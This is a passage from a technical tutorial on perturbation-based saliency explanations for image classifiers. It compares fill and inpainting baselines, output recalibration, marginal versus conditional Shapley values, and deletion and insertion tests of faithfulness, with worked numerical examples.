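The comparison in step 3 is called the weight of evidence. If hiding the grass lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.9 to 0.8, the odds fall from 9 to 4, and the weight of evidence is log₂(9/4), or about 1.2 bits. A negative value means the region counted against the class. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the prediction and parts of its body opposed it. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the network took the body as evidence for "white wolf", its second choice.

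The replacement pixels came from two sampling methods. Marginal sampling copies the same window from other photographs, so part of a kitchen may cover the cow's face. Conditional sampling uses a multivariate normal model of 14 × 14 patches to predict the window from the narrow frame of pixels around it. These replacements fit their immediate surroundings, but the frame contains too little of the picture for the model to take the cow into account.

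Conditional sampling also changes what the attribution means, because a pixel gets a high value only if it matters to the class and its neighbours do not predict it. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage, since predictable pixels are redundant. Judging by eye on a small set of images, they found the resulting maps more concentrated on the object. But if the network relies on a predictable pixel, the map will understate that reliance. The next section examines this problem with correlated regions.

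Averaging over many fills makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it requires much more computation. An image 224 pixels wide has 46,225 window positions, so drawing ten samples at each one takes over 460,000 forward passes. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image on the hardware of the time, depending on the network.

### Inpainting with generative models

A generative inpainter can fill a hidden region using the whole visible image, not just a narrow border around it. Agarwal and Nguyen added one, DeepFill-v1, to three existing methods: the sliding patch, LIME and a simplified version of the learned deletion mask. They left the rest of each method unchanged, so differences between its original and modified maps came from the fill.

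One of their photographs shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. ResNet-50 gave a picture of a freight car a score of 0.832. When LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, the score fell to 0.003. When the same parts were inpainted instead, it was 0.898. Greying out part of the car itself lowered the score only to 0.391, a smaller drop than greying out the background caused.

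The effect extended beyond one picture. LIME made 100,000 copies of 200 images with regions greyed out, and for about a fifth of them the classifier's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. The top labels of the inpainted copies were spread almost evenly. Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much the score changed when a sliding patch lay entirely outside the object's bounding box. The average change was 0.09 with a grey patch and 0.04 with an inpainted one.

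The maps improved modestly. When Agarwal and Nguyen used them to locate objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the error fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for the sliding patch, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME and from 24.4% to 24.0% for the learned mask. As with the pointing game, locating the object more accurately does not show that the network used it. The maps also did better on the deletion score, but computing that score involves blacking out pixels, which creates a baseline problem of its own that a later section discusses.

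*Inpainting Insights* (2026) replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter with 27 million parameters, and introduced the resulting version of LIME as LILI. On the band-aid photograph, LILI ranked the band-aid first, which none of the eight constant fills had done. LILI can also widen each mask by a few pixels, because superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object uncovered. In one photograph, the mask covered almost all of three rose hips, and LaMa redrew them from the leftover edges. With a wider mask, LaMa drew background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

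The paper evaluated realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's activations on two sets of images, with lower values meaning greater similarity. Copies filled by LaMa scored 6.7 against real photographs, copies with plain superpixel colours 30.5 and copies filled by DeepFill 56.5. By this measure, DeepFill, the older inpainter, was less realistic than flat colour. However, a fill that removed nothing would also score very well, so a low distance can mean either that the replacement looks natural or that the object is still there.

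LILI's maps also scored best on a saliency metric, which measures whether the classifier still recognises the image when it is cropped to the smallest rectangle around the highlighted regions. Lower scores are better, and the average over 100 images was −1.82 for LILI with masks widened by 3 pixels and −1.63 for ordinary LIME. Widening the masks by 8 pixels instead worsened LILI's average to −1.69. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME.

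Studies disagree on whether inpainting makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen found that it made LIME's maps more consistent across random seeds, but ordinary LIME was the most consistent in the ten-run comparison from *Inpainting Insights* described earlier. Agarwal and Nguyen compared inpainting with a grey fill, while *Inpainting Insights* compared it with filling each superpixel with its mean colour. *Inpainting Insights* also suggests that the instability arises because an inpainter draws different content in the same region depending on which other regions are hidden.

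Inpainting can also answer more specific questions than "what if this region were missing?" Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. Of 76 test images, 44 had detections above the confidence threshold. The researchers outlined the seals with a segmentation model and edited the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, in three ways:

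- They replaced the seals with ice or water. In 36 of the 44 images, no detection remained.
- They asked for boats in place of the seals. Only 20 edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector labelled half of those boats as seals.
- They pasted the original seals onto 15 new backgrounds, from beaches to offices. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 images, or 6.4%, but did so in 31.8% of the beach scenes.

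These edits suggest that the detector relies mainly on the animals, not the ice around them. They also show that the detector confuses some boats with seals, which a heat map would not have revealed. More pictures of boats in the training data might fix this. The removal result alone does not show that inpainting was necessary, because a grey patch over the seal might also have ended the detection.

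### The inpainter as a second opaque model

With an inpainted baseline, v(S) depends on both the classifier and the inpainter, which is also an opaque neural network. If the score stays high after the investigator hides the cow's ears, the classifier may not need the ears, or the inpainter may have drawn new ones.

The rose hips show that this happens, and the seal study has a similar unexplained result. In 24 of the attempts to insert a boat, Stable Diffusion removed the seal but drew no boat. The reported totals imply that the detector still found a seal in 8 of those images. It may have responded to remnants of the animal, to something the generator drew, or to ice that it would mistake for a seal in any photograph. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also describe two replacements that look similar, one with no detection and one with a detection at a confidence of 0.45. They used one random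 seed throughout, so they did not measure how often a different seed would have changed the result.

Inpainters also do worse when little of the image is visible. Agarwal and Nguyen hid the background of 50 bird photographs and used DeepFill to fill it in from the bird alone, which produced unrealistic scenes with beaks and feathers in the background. This is a serious problem for Shapley values and preservation masks because both depend on nearly empty images. Inpainters are much better suited to removing one object from an otherwise intact scene.

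Defenders of inpainting can reply that grey patches are no more neutral and do more damage, as the freight car showed. That is a good reason to prefer a realistic fill for a single deletion. However, the investigator still has to inspect the filled images, because a redrawn ear looks like part of the photograph, while a grey patch is obvious. Inspecting them is easy for ten deletions but impractical for a thousand random masks.

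### Correcting the output instead of the image

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the fill and the network as they are and correct the network's outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of logits that the network returns for a masked image and transforms it into

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square matrix and b a list of numbers, one per class. To fit them, the investigator needs pairs of a clean image and a masked copy, with the network's outputs for both. The target is the class that the network predicted for the clean image, so nobody has to label anything. The fit minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the corrected output gives the target class a low probability. This problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. In the researchers' timing tests, every fit took at most five seconds.

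The bias depends on how much of the image is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. For images, they used rates from 0/16 to 15/16. LIME or SHAP then runs as usual, except that each masked copy's logits pass through the correction for the nearest rate.

Missingness bias can be measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies predicted for masked images and those predicted for clean ones, which is zero when the frequencies match. On one of three medical image collections, the calibration method MCal reduced it from 0.170 to 0.0088. With two classes, equally frequent in the clean predictions, and natural logarithms, this would correspond to a shift from a 78–22 split to a 57–43 split in the masked predictions. MCal often beat retraining too, but retraining did better on brain scans, and a single correction for all masking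 rates usually did worse than retraining. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the original confidence better after calibration.

Matching class frequencies is a weak test because a network that guessed at random in the right proportions would pass it, so the improvement in the explanations matters more. All the benchmarks are medical, and the image tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the fit may memorise its training pairs. They suggest penalising large values or restricting W to rescaling each logit separately.

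Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, address a related defect. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Networks often lose this property on masked images, and then a fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.6 need not reflect a matching loss of evidence. Decker and colleagues prove that the average benefit of seeing a set of regions S, measured as the reduction in cross-entropy, has three parts:

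benefit of S = bias of the fully hidden baseline + information that the output carries about the label − calibration error

Two equally informative sets can therefore appear unequal if the network is more overconfident with one of them visible than with the other.

The theory is much weaker for explanations of single images. Decker and colleagues bound the mean squared difference between an attribution map and the one a perfectly calibrated network would give. The bound is 2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)), where C is the largest calibration error and δ is the chance that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, the square root alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound excludes no possible value. The case for recalibrating a network to improve single maps therefore has to rest on the experiments.

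Their method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 2. ReCalX groups masked copies into ranges by the share of the image hidden and fits one temperature for each range, using 200 labelled images and ten masked copies of each. The table shows the largest calibration error at any masking level on ImageNet.

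| Network | Fill | Original | One temperature, fitted on clean images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ResNet50 | blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| DenseNet121 | blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| ViT | zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ViT | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

Blurring the hidden region caused far less miscalibration than filling it with zeros in two of these networks but not in ResNet50, so no single fill is safest for every classifier. Ordinary temperature scaling made the transformer's miscalibration worse.

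Calibration improved the explanations less than it improved the probabilities. Decker and colleagues measured how much a map changes after a tiny change to the image, averaged over 200 photographs. With zeros as the fill, calibration reduced this sensitivity from 1.47 to 1.13 for KernelSHAP on DenseNet121, but only from 1.43 to 1.36 on ResNet50. They also removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model, and found that the calibrated rankings identified more important features. They ran these tests on tabular data, not images.

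ReCalX divides all logits by the same positive number, so it never changes the predicted class and cannot help when the network classifies a half-hidden photograph as a maze. MCal can restore the right label because W mixes the logits of different classes, but the map then explains a corrected function whose predictions differ from the network's own.

Corrections that depend on the masking rate can also create false attributions. Suppose that a patch of sky never affects the logits, which stay at 4 and 0. If hiding the patch moves the copy from a range of masking rates with temperature 1 to one with temperature 2, the score falls from 0.98 to 0.88, and the explanation attributes the drop to the sky. Using a single correction for all masking rates avoids this but fits each rate less well.

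### A procedure for choosing a fill

An investigator can run most of these checks with black-box access and a few hundred queries, not counting the queries needed to produce the maps.

1. **Fill the whole image and read the output.** An ideal blank would return roughly the overall frequency of each class, which is 0.001 for a thousand equally common classes. A much higher score for the class under study means that the fill resembles that class or, like blur, leaves evidence behind. Record the top label too.
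2. **Hide a random half of the regions in about a hundred varied photographs.** Count the top labels. If many copies share a few unrelated labels, such as "maze" or "jigsaw puzzle", the fill is biasing the network.
3. **Hide only regions that seem irrelevant,** such as the dark border of a scan. If the score drops sharply, repeat the test with another fill. A drop that disappears probably came from the fill, and one that persists may point to a real cue that the investigator had overlooked.
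4. **Make the map with at least three different kinds of fill,** for example grey, blur and inpainting, with the same regions and masks. Three shades of grey are too similar for their agreement to mean much. Treat a region as important only if it ranks high with every fill, and show the separate maps if they disagree.
5. **Inspect inpainted copies by eye.** Widen the mask by a few pixels if parts of the object return, and repeat the important edits with several random seeds.
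6. **Consider recalibration if the bias persists** and the interface returns the scores of all classes. Present the corrected map next to the original one.
7. **Report the choice in enough detail for someone to repeat it.** This includes the exact colour and whether it went in before or after normalisation, the blur radius or noise distribution, the inpainter's version, seed and mask margin, and the score of the blank image.

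## Correlated and duplicate evidence in the image

Hiding either the cow's ears or its muzzle leaves the score at 0.9, but hiding both lowers it to 0.2 because the two are duplicate evidence.

Averaging over many masks gives duplicate regions some credit, but each region's share shrinks as the number of duplicates grows. Suppose the photograph contains k interchangeable regions and the score rises by 0.7 when at least one of them is visible, while the grass still adds 0.1. Revealing one of the k regions changes the score only when the mask hides the other k − 1.

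| Interchangeable regions | Single deletion | Average effect, each region visible half the time | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.088 |

The grass gets 0.1 in every column. When there are four duplicates, the grass ranks above each of them in a RISE map or a wide-kernel LIME map. When there are eight, it also ranks above each of them in a Shapley map, even though the duplicates together still add seven times as much as the grass. A photograph with plenty of evidence for its class can therefore produce a map in which the background is brightest.

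### Neighbouring regions and scattered evidence

Neighbouring regions often duplicate each other because they show parts of the same thing. A superpixel from the middle of a cow's flank has much the same colour and texture as those around it, so hiding it may remove almost no information.

Cutting the image into smaller superpixels makes duplicate evidence harder to detect. Suppose the network adds 0.7 to the score whenever at least a quarter of the coat is visible, and each superpixel is hidden at random half the time. If the coat consists of four superpixels, each has an average effect of 0.088, and the four effects sum to 0.35. If it consists of sixteen, each has an average effect of about 0.01, and the sum falls to 0.16. The Shapley values sum to 0.7 in both cases, but with sixteen superpixels each gets only 0.044, which sampling noise can easily hide.

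A larger patch can cover a whole flank, but not evidence at opposite ends of a picture. Random masks rarely hide such evidence completely. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) makes this point about a classifier of hair colour. If the hair fills ten superpixels and a mask hides each with probability 1/2, one mask in 1,024 hides all of it. A LIME run with 800 masked copies would probably contain at most one such mask.

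Covering part of an image with a patch cannot separate the effect of colour or texture from that of shape. Fur colour, for example, is present in every part of an animal, so a patch that removes the colour also removes the shape, and the drop in the score could be due to either. Filling superpixels with their mean colour leaves most of the colour in place, so it does little to test whether the network used colour.

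### Conditional and marginal removal

Correlation also affects what a hidden region should contain. Marginal and conditional sampling, introduced earlier for replacement pixels, give two versions of v(S). Marginal removal draws the hidden values without regard to the visible ones. Conditional removal sets v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the expected output given the visible values.

Sarpong and Commey describe a fixed baseline as the limiting case of marginal removal, with a single replacement. A good inpainter comes closer to conditional removal. Marginal and conditional removal agree only when the features are independent.

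The example from Janzing and colleagues of two features that are always equal shows how much the choice can matter. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and each feature is 1 half the time. For an input with both features equal to 1, the four values of v are:

| Visible features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional removal, the feature added first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25. Under marginal removal, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0. Both pairs of values sum to 0.5, so the efficiency axiom gives no basis for choosing between them.

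### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of f should give nothing to an input that f ignores. Conditional values can credit the ignored input x₂ without breaking Shapley's dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game v, and revealing x₂ changes v in the conditional game. But a user wants to know about the classifier rather than the game. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal expectations are the right choice and that attempts to "improve" the approximation are mistaken.

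They also compared the two on linear functions, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal values came closer to this standard, but the comparison is circular because that formula is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear function.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness review, this could make a model appear to use a feature that its developers had excluded. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows more generally that conditional Shapley values can credit an input the function ignores, while marginal Shapley values never do.

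Sundararajan and Najmi's other objection to conditional removal is especially serious for photographs. If each feature value of an input occurs nowhere else in the data, fixing any one of them leaves that input as the only match. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same Shapley value. A patch of a photograph almost never recurs pixel for pixel, so conditional removal for images depends on a generative model or some other rule for what counts as similar. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, which gives the v(S) that most image methods use.

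### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal combines values that cannot occur together. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record with both "never married" and "husband". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show the same problem with handwritten digits spliced together from different images. The data manifold is the set of inputs that the data can plausibly produce, and a network's training is a poor guide to how it behaves on other inputs.

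Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial data. Each input had 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings contradicted the other fifteen, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The outlier detector was always right, but its marginal Shapley values failed to rank the five highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. The conditional values failed far less often. Splicing readings from different inputs had created new outliers, and the marginal values partly reflected those.

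Their other experiment used a model that predicts income from census data. They fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on recorded sex, and it still made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. The zero correctly describes the model's use of that one input, but the remaining inputs can stand in for sex, and an auditor who looks only at the marginal value would miss that.

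*shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports the more formal argument that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) finds that a developer who wants to deceive can manipulate even accurately computed conditional values by changing the model's behaviour off the manifold.

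### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on what the user wants to learn. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. This lowered the predicted risk far more when they used the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking can include features that the model ignores, and changing those has no effect.

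Their second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. For a biologist looking for genes worth testing, it hardly matters which of several correlated genes the lasso picked.

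Someone who judges an image classifier usually wants to know how the model responds to its input, like the loan applicant, rather than how features are related in the data, like the biologist. Suppose an inpainter sees only the grass in the cow picture and draws a cow's head in half of its attempts. The average score for "grass alone" rises from 0.2 to 0.55, and the explanation credits the grass for a head that the inpainter added. This score is a fair measure of how well grass predicts the classifier's answer in ordinary photographs, but a poor measure of how the classifier responds to grass. Chen and colleagues also think that most explanations should be true to the model. The evidence from Frye and colleagues still counts against relying on grey patches alone, so a marginal finding is more convincing when it also holds with a realistic fill.

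### POMELO

Ademi and colleagues take the side of the data. POMELO extends LIME with a generative model that changes the whole image at once, so that correlated regions can change together wherever they are. It works as follows:

1. Convert the photograph into the generative model's internal code, change the code at random and turn it back into an image. One version uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps images to random noise and back. Another uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.
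2. Measure how much each superpixel has changed. Its value is 1 if it is identical to the original and approaches 0 as the pixel difference approaches the largest possible one.
3. Fit LIME's weighted linear model to these values instead of to zeros and ones.

They tested POMELO on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with a ResNet18 that classified hair as blond, black, grey, brown or bald with 91% accuracy. To check whether the altered copies resembled real portraits, they scored the copies by how far their activations in a network lay from those of training images, so a lower score means a more typical image.

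| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real validation portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion | 415 |
| Inpainted superpixels | 418 |
| Mean-colour superpixels | 423 |
| Blurred superpixels | 496 |
| Grey superpixels | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 640 |
| Black superpixels | 717 |

By this measure, portraits with black patches are less typical than CIFAR-10 pictures, which come from a different dataset. The black fill also pushed predictions towards "black hair". Mean colour, LIME's default fill, comes close to the generative models, so the objection that filled images are unnatural is weaker against LIME's default than against black or grey.

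POMELO's maps, especially those from the flow, overlapped more with human-made annotation masks than LIME's did. As Ademi and colleagues acknowledge, this overlap does not show that the maps match what the classifier used. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generative model would change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both. The linear fit cannot separate two regions that change by equal amounts in every copy, because the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. A ridge penalty splits that sum equally, which again gives the conditional answer of 0.25 and 0.25. Ademi and colleagues regard highlighting both regions as useful for finding spurious correlations, and it is useful if the investigator then edits the eyes alone to see whether the classifier responds.

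Generating 1,000 copies took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with 2 for ordinary LIME. The same copies work with any segmentation, so region sizes can be compared without generating new ones. But the generative model requires the classifier's training images or similar ones, and portraits 64 pixels wide are much easier to generate than arbitrary photographs.

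### Added cues as a test of explainers

Researchers can also study correlated evidence by adding a cue that the classifier could not have learned. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to distinguish circles from squares. In one test set, they added a bright pixel to the top left corner of every picture of a square. The pixel predicts the label perfectly, but no training image contained it, so they expected a good explanation to ignore it.

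They call the failure they are looking for explanatory inversion, meaning that an explanation follows the model's output instead of how the input produces that output. Their score is

√((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

where R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output when they perturb the features, and F measures how well the attributions match the features' measured effects. Zero is best and 1, or 100%, is worst.

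They also propose a fix, Reproduce-by-Poking. It perturbs each feature slightly, three times by default, without changing the prediction, and recomputes the attributions. It then divides each attribution by 1 + λδ, where δ is the average change in that attribution and λ sets the strength of the correction. The table gives the inversion scores for the shapes as percentages.

| Method | No cue | With cue | No cue, repaired | With cue, repaired |
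|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 46.4 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| LIME | 53.8 | 62.1 | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| Occlusion | 45.6 | 58.4 | 41.9 | 48.7 |

The repair lowers every score in the table, most of all for SHAP. The paper's headline figure of 1.8% is the average reduction, across images, tables and text, in how much the cue raises the score, not in the score itself. For LIME on images, though, the cue raised the score by 8.3 points before the repair and by 9.9 after it.

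The score probably does not measure inversion. A faithful attribution should also change when the output changes, but that change raises R and counts against the method. Tan and colleagues also assume, without measuring it, that the network ignores the bright pixel. If an occlusion map marks the corner, covering the corner changed the output, so the map may be correctly showing the network's reaction to the bright pixel.

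A fairer cue test starts by adding and removing the cue in several images and recording the class score. An explainer should then mark the cue in images where the score changes and leave it unmarked where the score stays the same.

### Changing a property instead of a place

Evidence without a location needs a different kind of perturbation. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (WACV 2026), Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to change a named property of one photograph, such as fur colour. They strengthen the edit in small steps and run the classifier on each version. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step. To separate a systematic effect from noise, they shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compare the original score with the scores from the shuffled orders.

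Changing an image in small steps can reveal effects that a before-and-after comparison would hide. Penzel and Denzler imagine an age classifier that rates a young person as older as their hair turns from brown to grey, then as young again once it is white, because bleached hair is fashionable.

One experiment compared three classifiers of cats and dogs: one trained on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. When the fur of a light dog was darkened, both biased classifiers changed their predictions and the unbiased one did not. Yet the scores for this dog were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The gap was clearer over all test pictures of dark cats, where the biased classifiers scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the unbiased one scored 0.0015. A single score should therefore be reported with the output curve.

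Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and heat maps predicted whether an edit would change the classifier's output. For each heat-map method, they measured how much the map changed between the original and edited pictures.

| Classifier | Property score | Occlusion | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 86.1% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Trained on dark cats | 84.3% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 58.6% |
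| Trained on dark dogs | 82.2% | 67.1% | 58.5% | 56.5% |

The comparison favours the property score, which measures changes in output, over heat maps, which are designed to show where evidence lies. It still shows that even heat maps from before and after the edit do not reliably show whether fur colour drives a decision.

Penzel and Denzler tested skin-lesion classifiers without an editing model. They blended coloured patches, which often accompany harmless moles in a public collection, into pictures of melanoma. A ResNet18 trained on data with this correlation had a score of 0.0053 and began to classify the melanomas as harmless. The score was 0.0006 after training without the patches. They also photographed toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP, a network that matches images to text, matched each view to the animal's name. The match was best from the side and worst near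 the front and back views, an effect of orientation that a heat map of a single photograph could not show.

This approach needs only the classifier's outputs, but the investigator has to name the property in advance. The editing model may also change more than instructed, so someone must check the edited pictures.

### Checking for duplicates

There are too many groups of regions to test them all, but inserting regions one at a time narrows the search. The investigator shows each region alone on the baseline and lists those that raise the score substantially. In the cow picture these are the ears and the muzzle. Hiding all the listed regions together in the full photograph lowers the score to 0.2, and restoring either one brings it back to 0.9, which identifies them as duplicates. For 50 regions this takes little more than 50 queries. Hiding several regions leaves a larger hole than hiding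 one, so the investigator should also hide an equal area elsewhere and compare the drops in score. The search can miss regions that raise the score only in combination, such as two pairs where either complete pair is enough. Repeating it with larger regions may catch them.

Segmenting the image at several region sizes, for example into 20, 50 and 150 superpixels, shows whether a bright area on the map depends on how finely the image was cut. The investigator can also compare the drop in score from hiding a large region with the sum of the drops from hiding its pieces one at a time. A larger joint drop points to duplicates, such as the ears and muzzle, while a smaller one suggests that each piece contributes less when the others are hidden. Logits are the safer scale for this comparison, as they are for interactions.

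The four-query test of interaction described earlier then shows how each pair of regions combines. Ten candidate regions form 45 pairs, but the pairs share queries, so 56 queries cover them all. The test can fail when there are three or more duplicates. If the cow also has horns that are sufficient alone, hiding the ears and muzzle changes nothing, and every pair appears not to interact. Hiding the horns throughout the test restores the interaction of −0.7 between ears and muzzle. The effect of removing all candidates together should therefore be measured before the pairs are tested.

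When evidence is scattered across the image, the investigator can outline everything of one kind, such as all the hair or all the wheels, and hide it in a single query. Converting the photograph to greyscale is an equally easy first test of whether the decision depends on colour.

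## Checking whether an explanation is faithful and stable

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier's output depends on, and stable if it stays nearly the same when nothing relevant has changed. Stability is easy to test and comes first, because an explanation that changes from run to run isn't worth testing further. Faithfulness is harder to test because the correct attributions for a real photograph are unknown.

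### Repeating the run

The first test is to regenerate the map with new random seeds. RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley values all depend on random masks, and ReX depends on random starting cuts. For RISE, this test needs no new queries, because an investigator who has run 4,000 masks can make one map from the first 2,000 and another from the rest. If the two maps rank the top regions differently, 4,000 masks are too few.

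It helps to change one source of randomness at a time. With LIME, keeping the superpixels fixed while drawing new masks isolates the sampling variance described earlier. A generative fill needs a separate test that keeps the masks fixed and changes the inpainter's seed. The investigator can then double the number of samples and check whether the top-ranked regions keep their ranks.

Repeating an explanation cannot reveal an error that occurs in every run. In the earlier example of missingness bias, an irrelevant patch of sky scored 0.02 because it was replaced with grey, and more masks would only estimate that 0.02 more precisely. Plain occlusion has no random step, so it passes this test by giving the same result every time, even if that result is wrong.

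### Deletion and insertion curves

The second test removes the pixels in the order that the map gives them. Petsiuk and colleagues compute the deletion score as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Set the next few pixels to zero, run the image and record the class score.
3. Repeat until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

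A small area under the deletion curve means that the score fell early, as it should with a good ranking. The insertion score instead starts from a baseline image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

This example treats the three regions of the cow picture as equal in size, so each step along the curve is one third wide. The area under each step is the average of the scores at its two ends times that width. The score starts at 0.9. Deleting the ears leaves it at 0.9, then deleting the muzzle lowers it to 0.2 and deleting the grass lowers it to 0.1. The total area is (0.90 + 0.55 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.53.

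| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ears, muzzle, grass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| ears, grass, muzzle | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 |
| grass, ears, muzzle | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.53 |

Both scores penalise the map from single deletions, which ranks the grass first. But the order with the best insertion area (ears, grass, muzzle) has the worst deletion area. Removing both duplicates early improves the deletion score. Adding the second duplicate right after the first doesn't improve the insertion score, so adding the grass next is better. A map can therefore do badly on one score without being wrong.

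Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, found that sharp maps get better deletion scores and spread-out maps get better insertion scores. They give this as the reason RISE does so well on insertion. They prefer deletion because it starts from the original photograph, while insertion starts from a black image that is very different from it.

These curves use only the order of the pixels. A map that gave the ears 0.9, the muzzle 0.5 and the grass 0.01 would score the same as the Shapley values of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1, so the test cannot detect attributions of the wrong size. The faithfulness estimate can in principle detect them, because it removes sets of pixels and correlates the sum of their attributions with the drop in the class score. Klotz and colleagues warn that this correlation becomes unstable when a class covers much of the image, because removing a few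 pixels has almost no effect on the score.

Classes that cover much of an image also affect the deletion curve. In one overhead image, the score for agricultural land was still 0.98 after the top-ranked 10% of pixels were removed, and 0.64 after half were removed. The score may fall this slowly because the image contains plenty of evidence for the class, not because the map is bad. Comparing maps of the same image is safer, with a random order of pixels as a control. If a map does no better than the random order, the test provides no evidence that its ranking contains information about the score.

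### When the map and the test share a fill

Deletion and insertion tests also perturb the image by replacing pixels with a baseline, so any problem the baseline can cause when making a saliency map can also arise when evaluating it.

The circularity is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is the sum of each pixel value xᵢ times a weight wᵢ. Replacing pixel i with the fill bᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whatever the other pixels contain, so the best deletion order ranks pixels by this product. The product is also the pixel's occlusion attribution for the same fill, so occlusion with that fill always gets the best possible result on the deletion test.

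Suppose pixel A has brightness 0.6 and weight 2, and pixel B has brightness 1 and weight 1. If removed pixels are filled with black, removing A lowers the score by 1.2 and removing B lowers it by 1.0, so A should rank first. If they are filled with a mid grey of 0.5, the drops are 0.2 and 0.5, so B should rank first. An occlusion map made with black therefore does well on a test that fills with black and poorly on one that fills with grey, although the classifier is the same in both.

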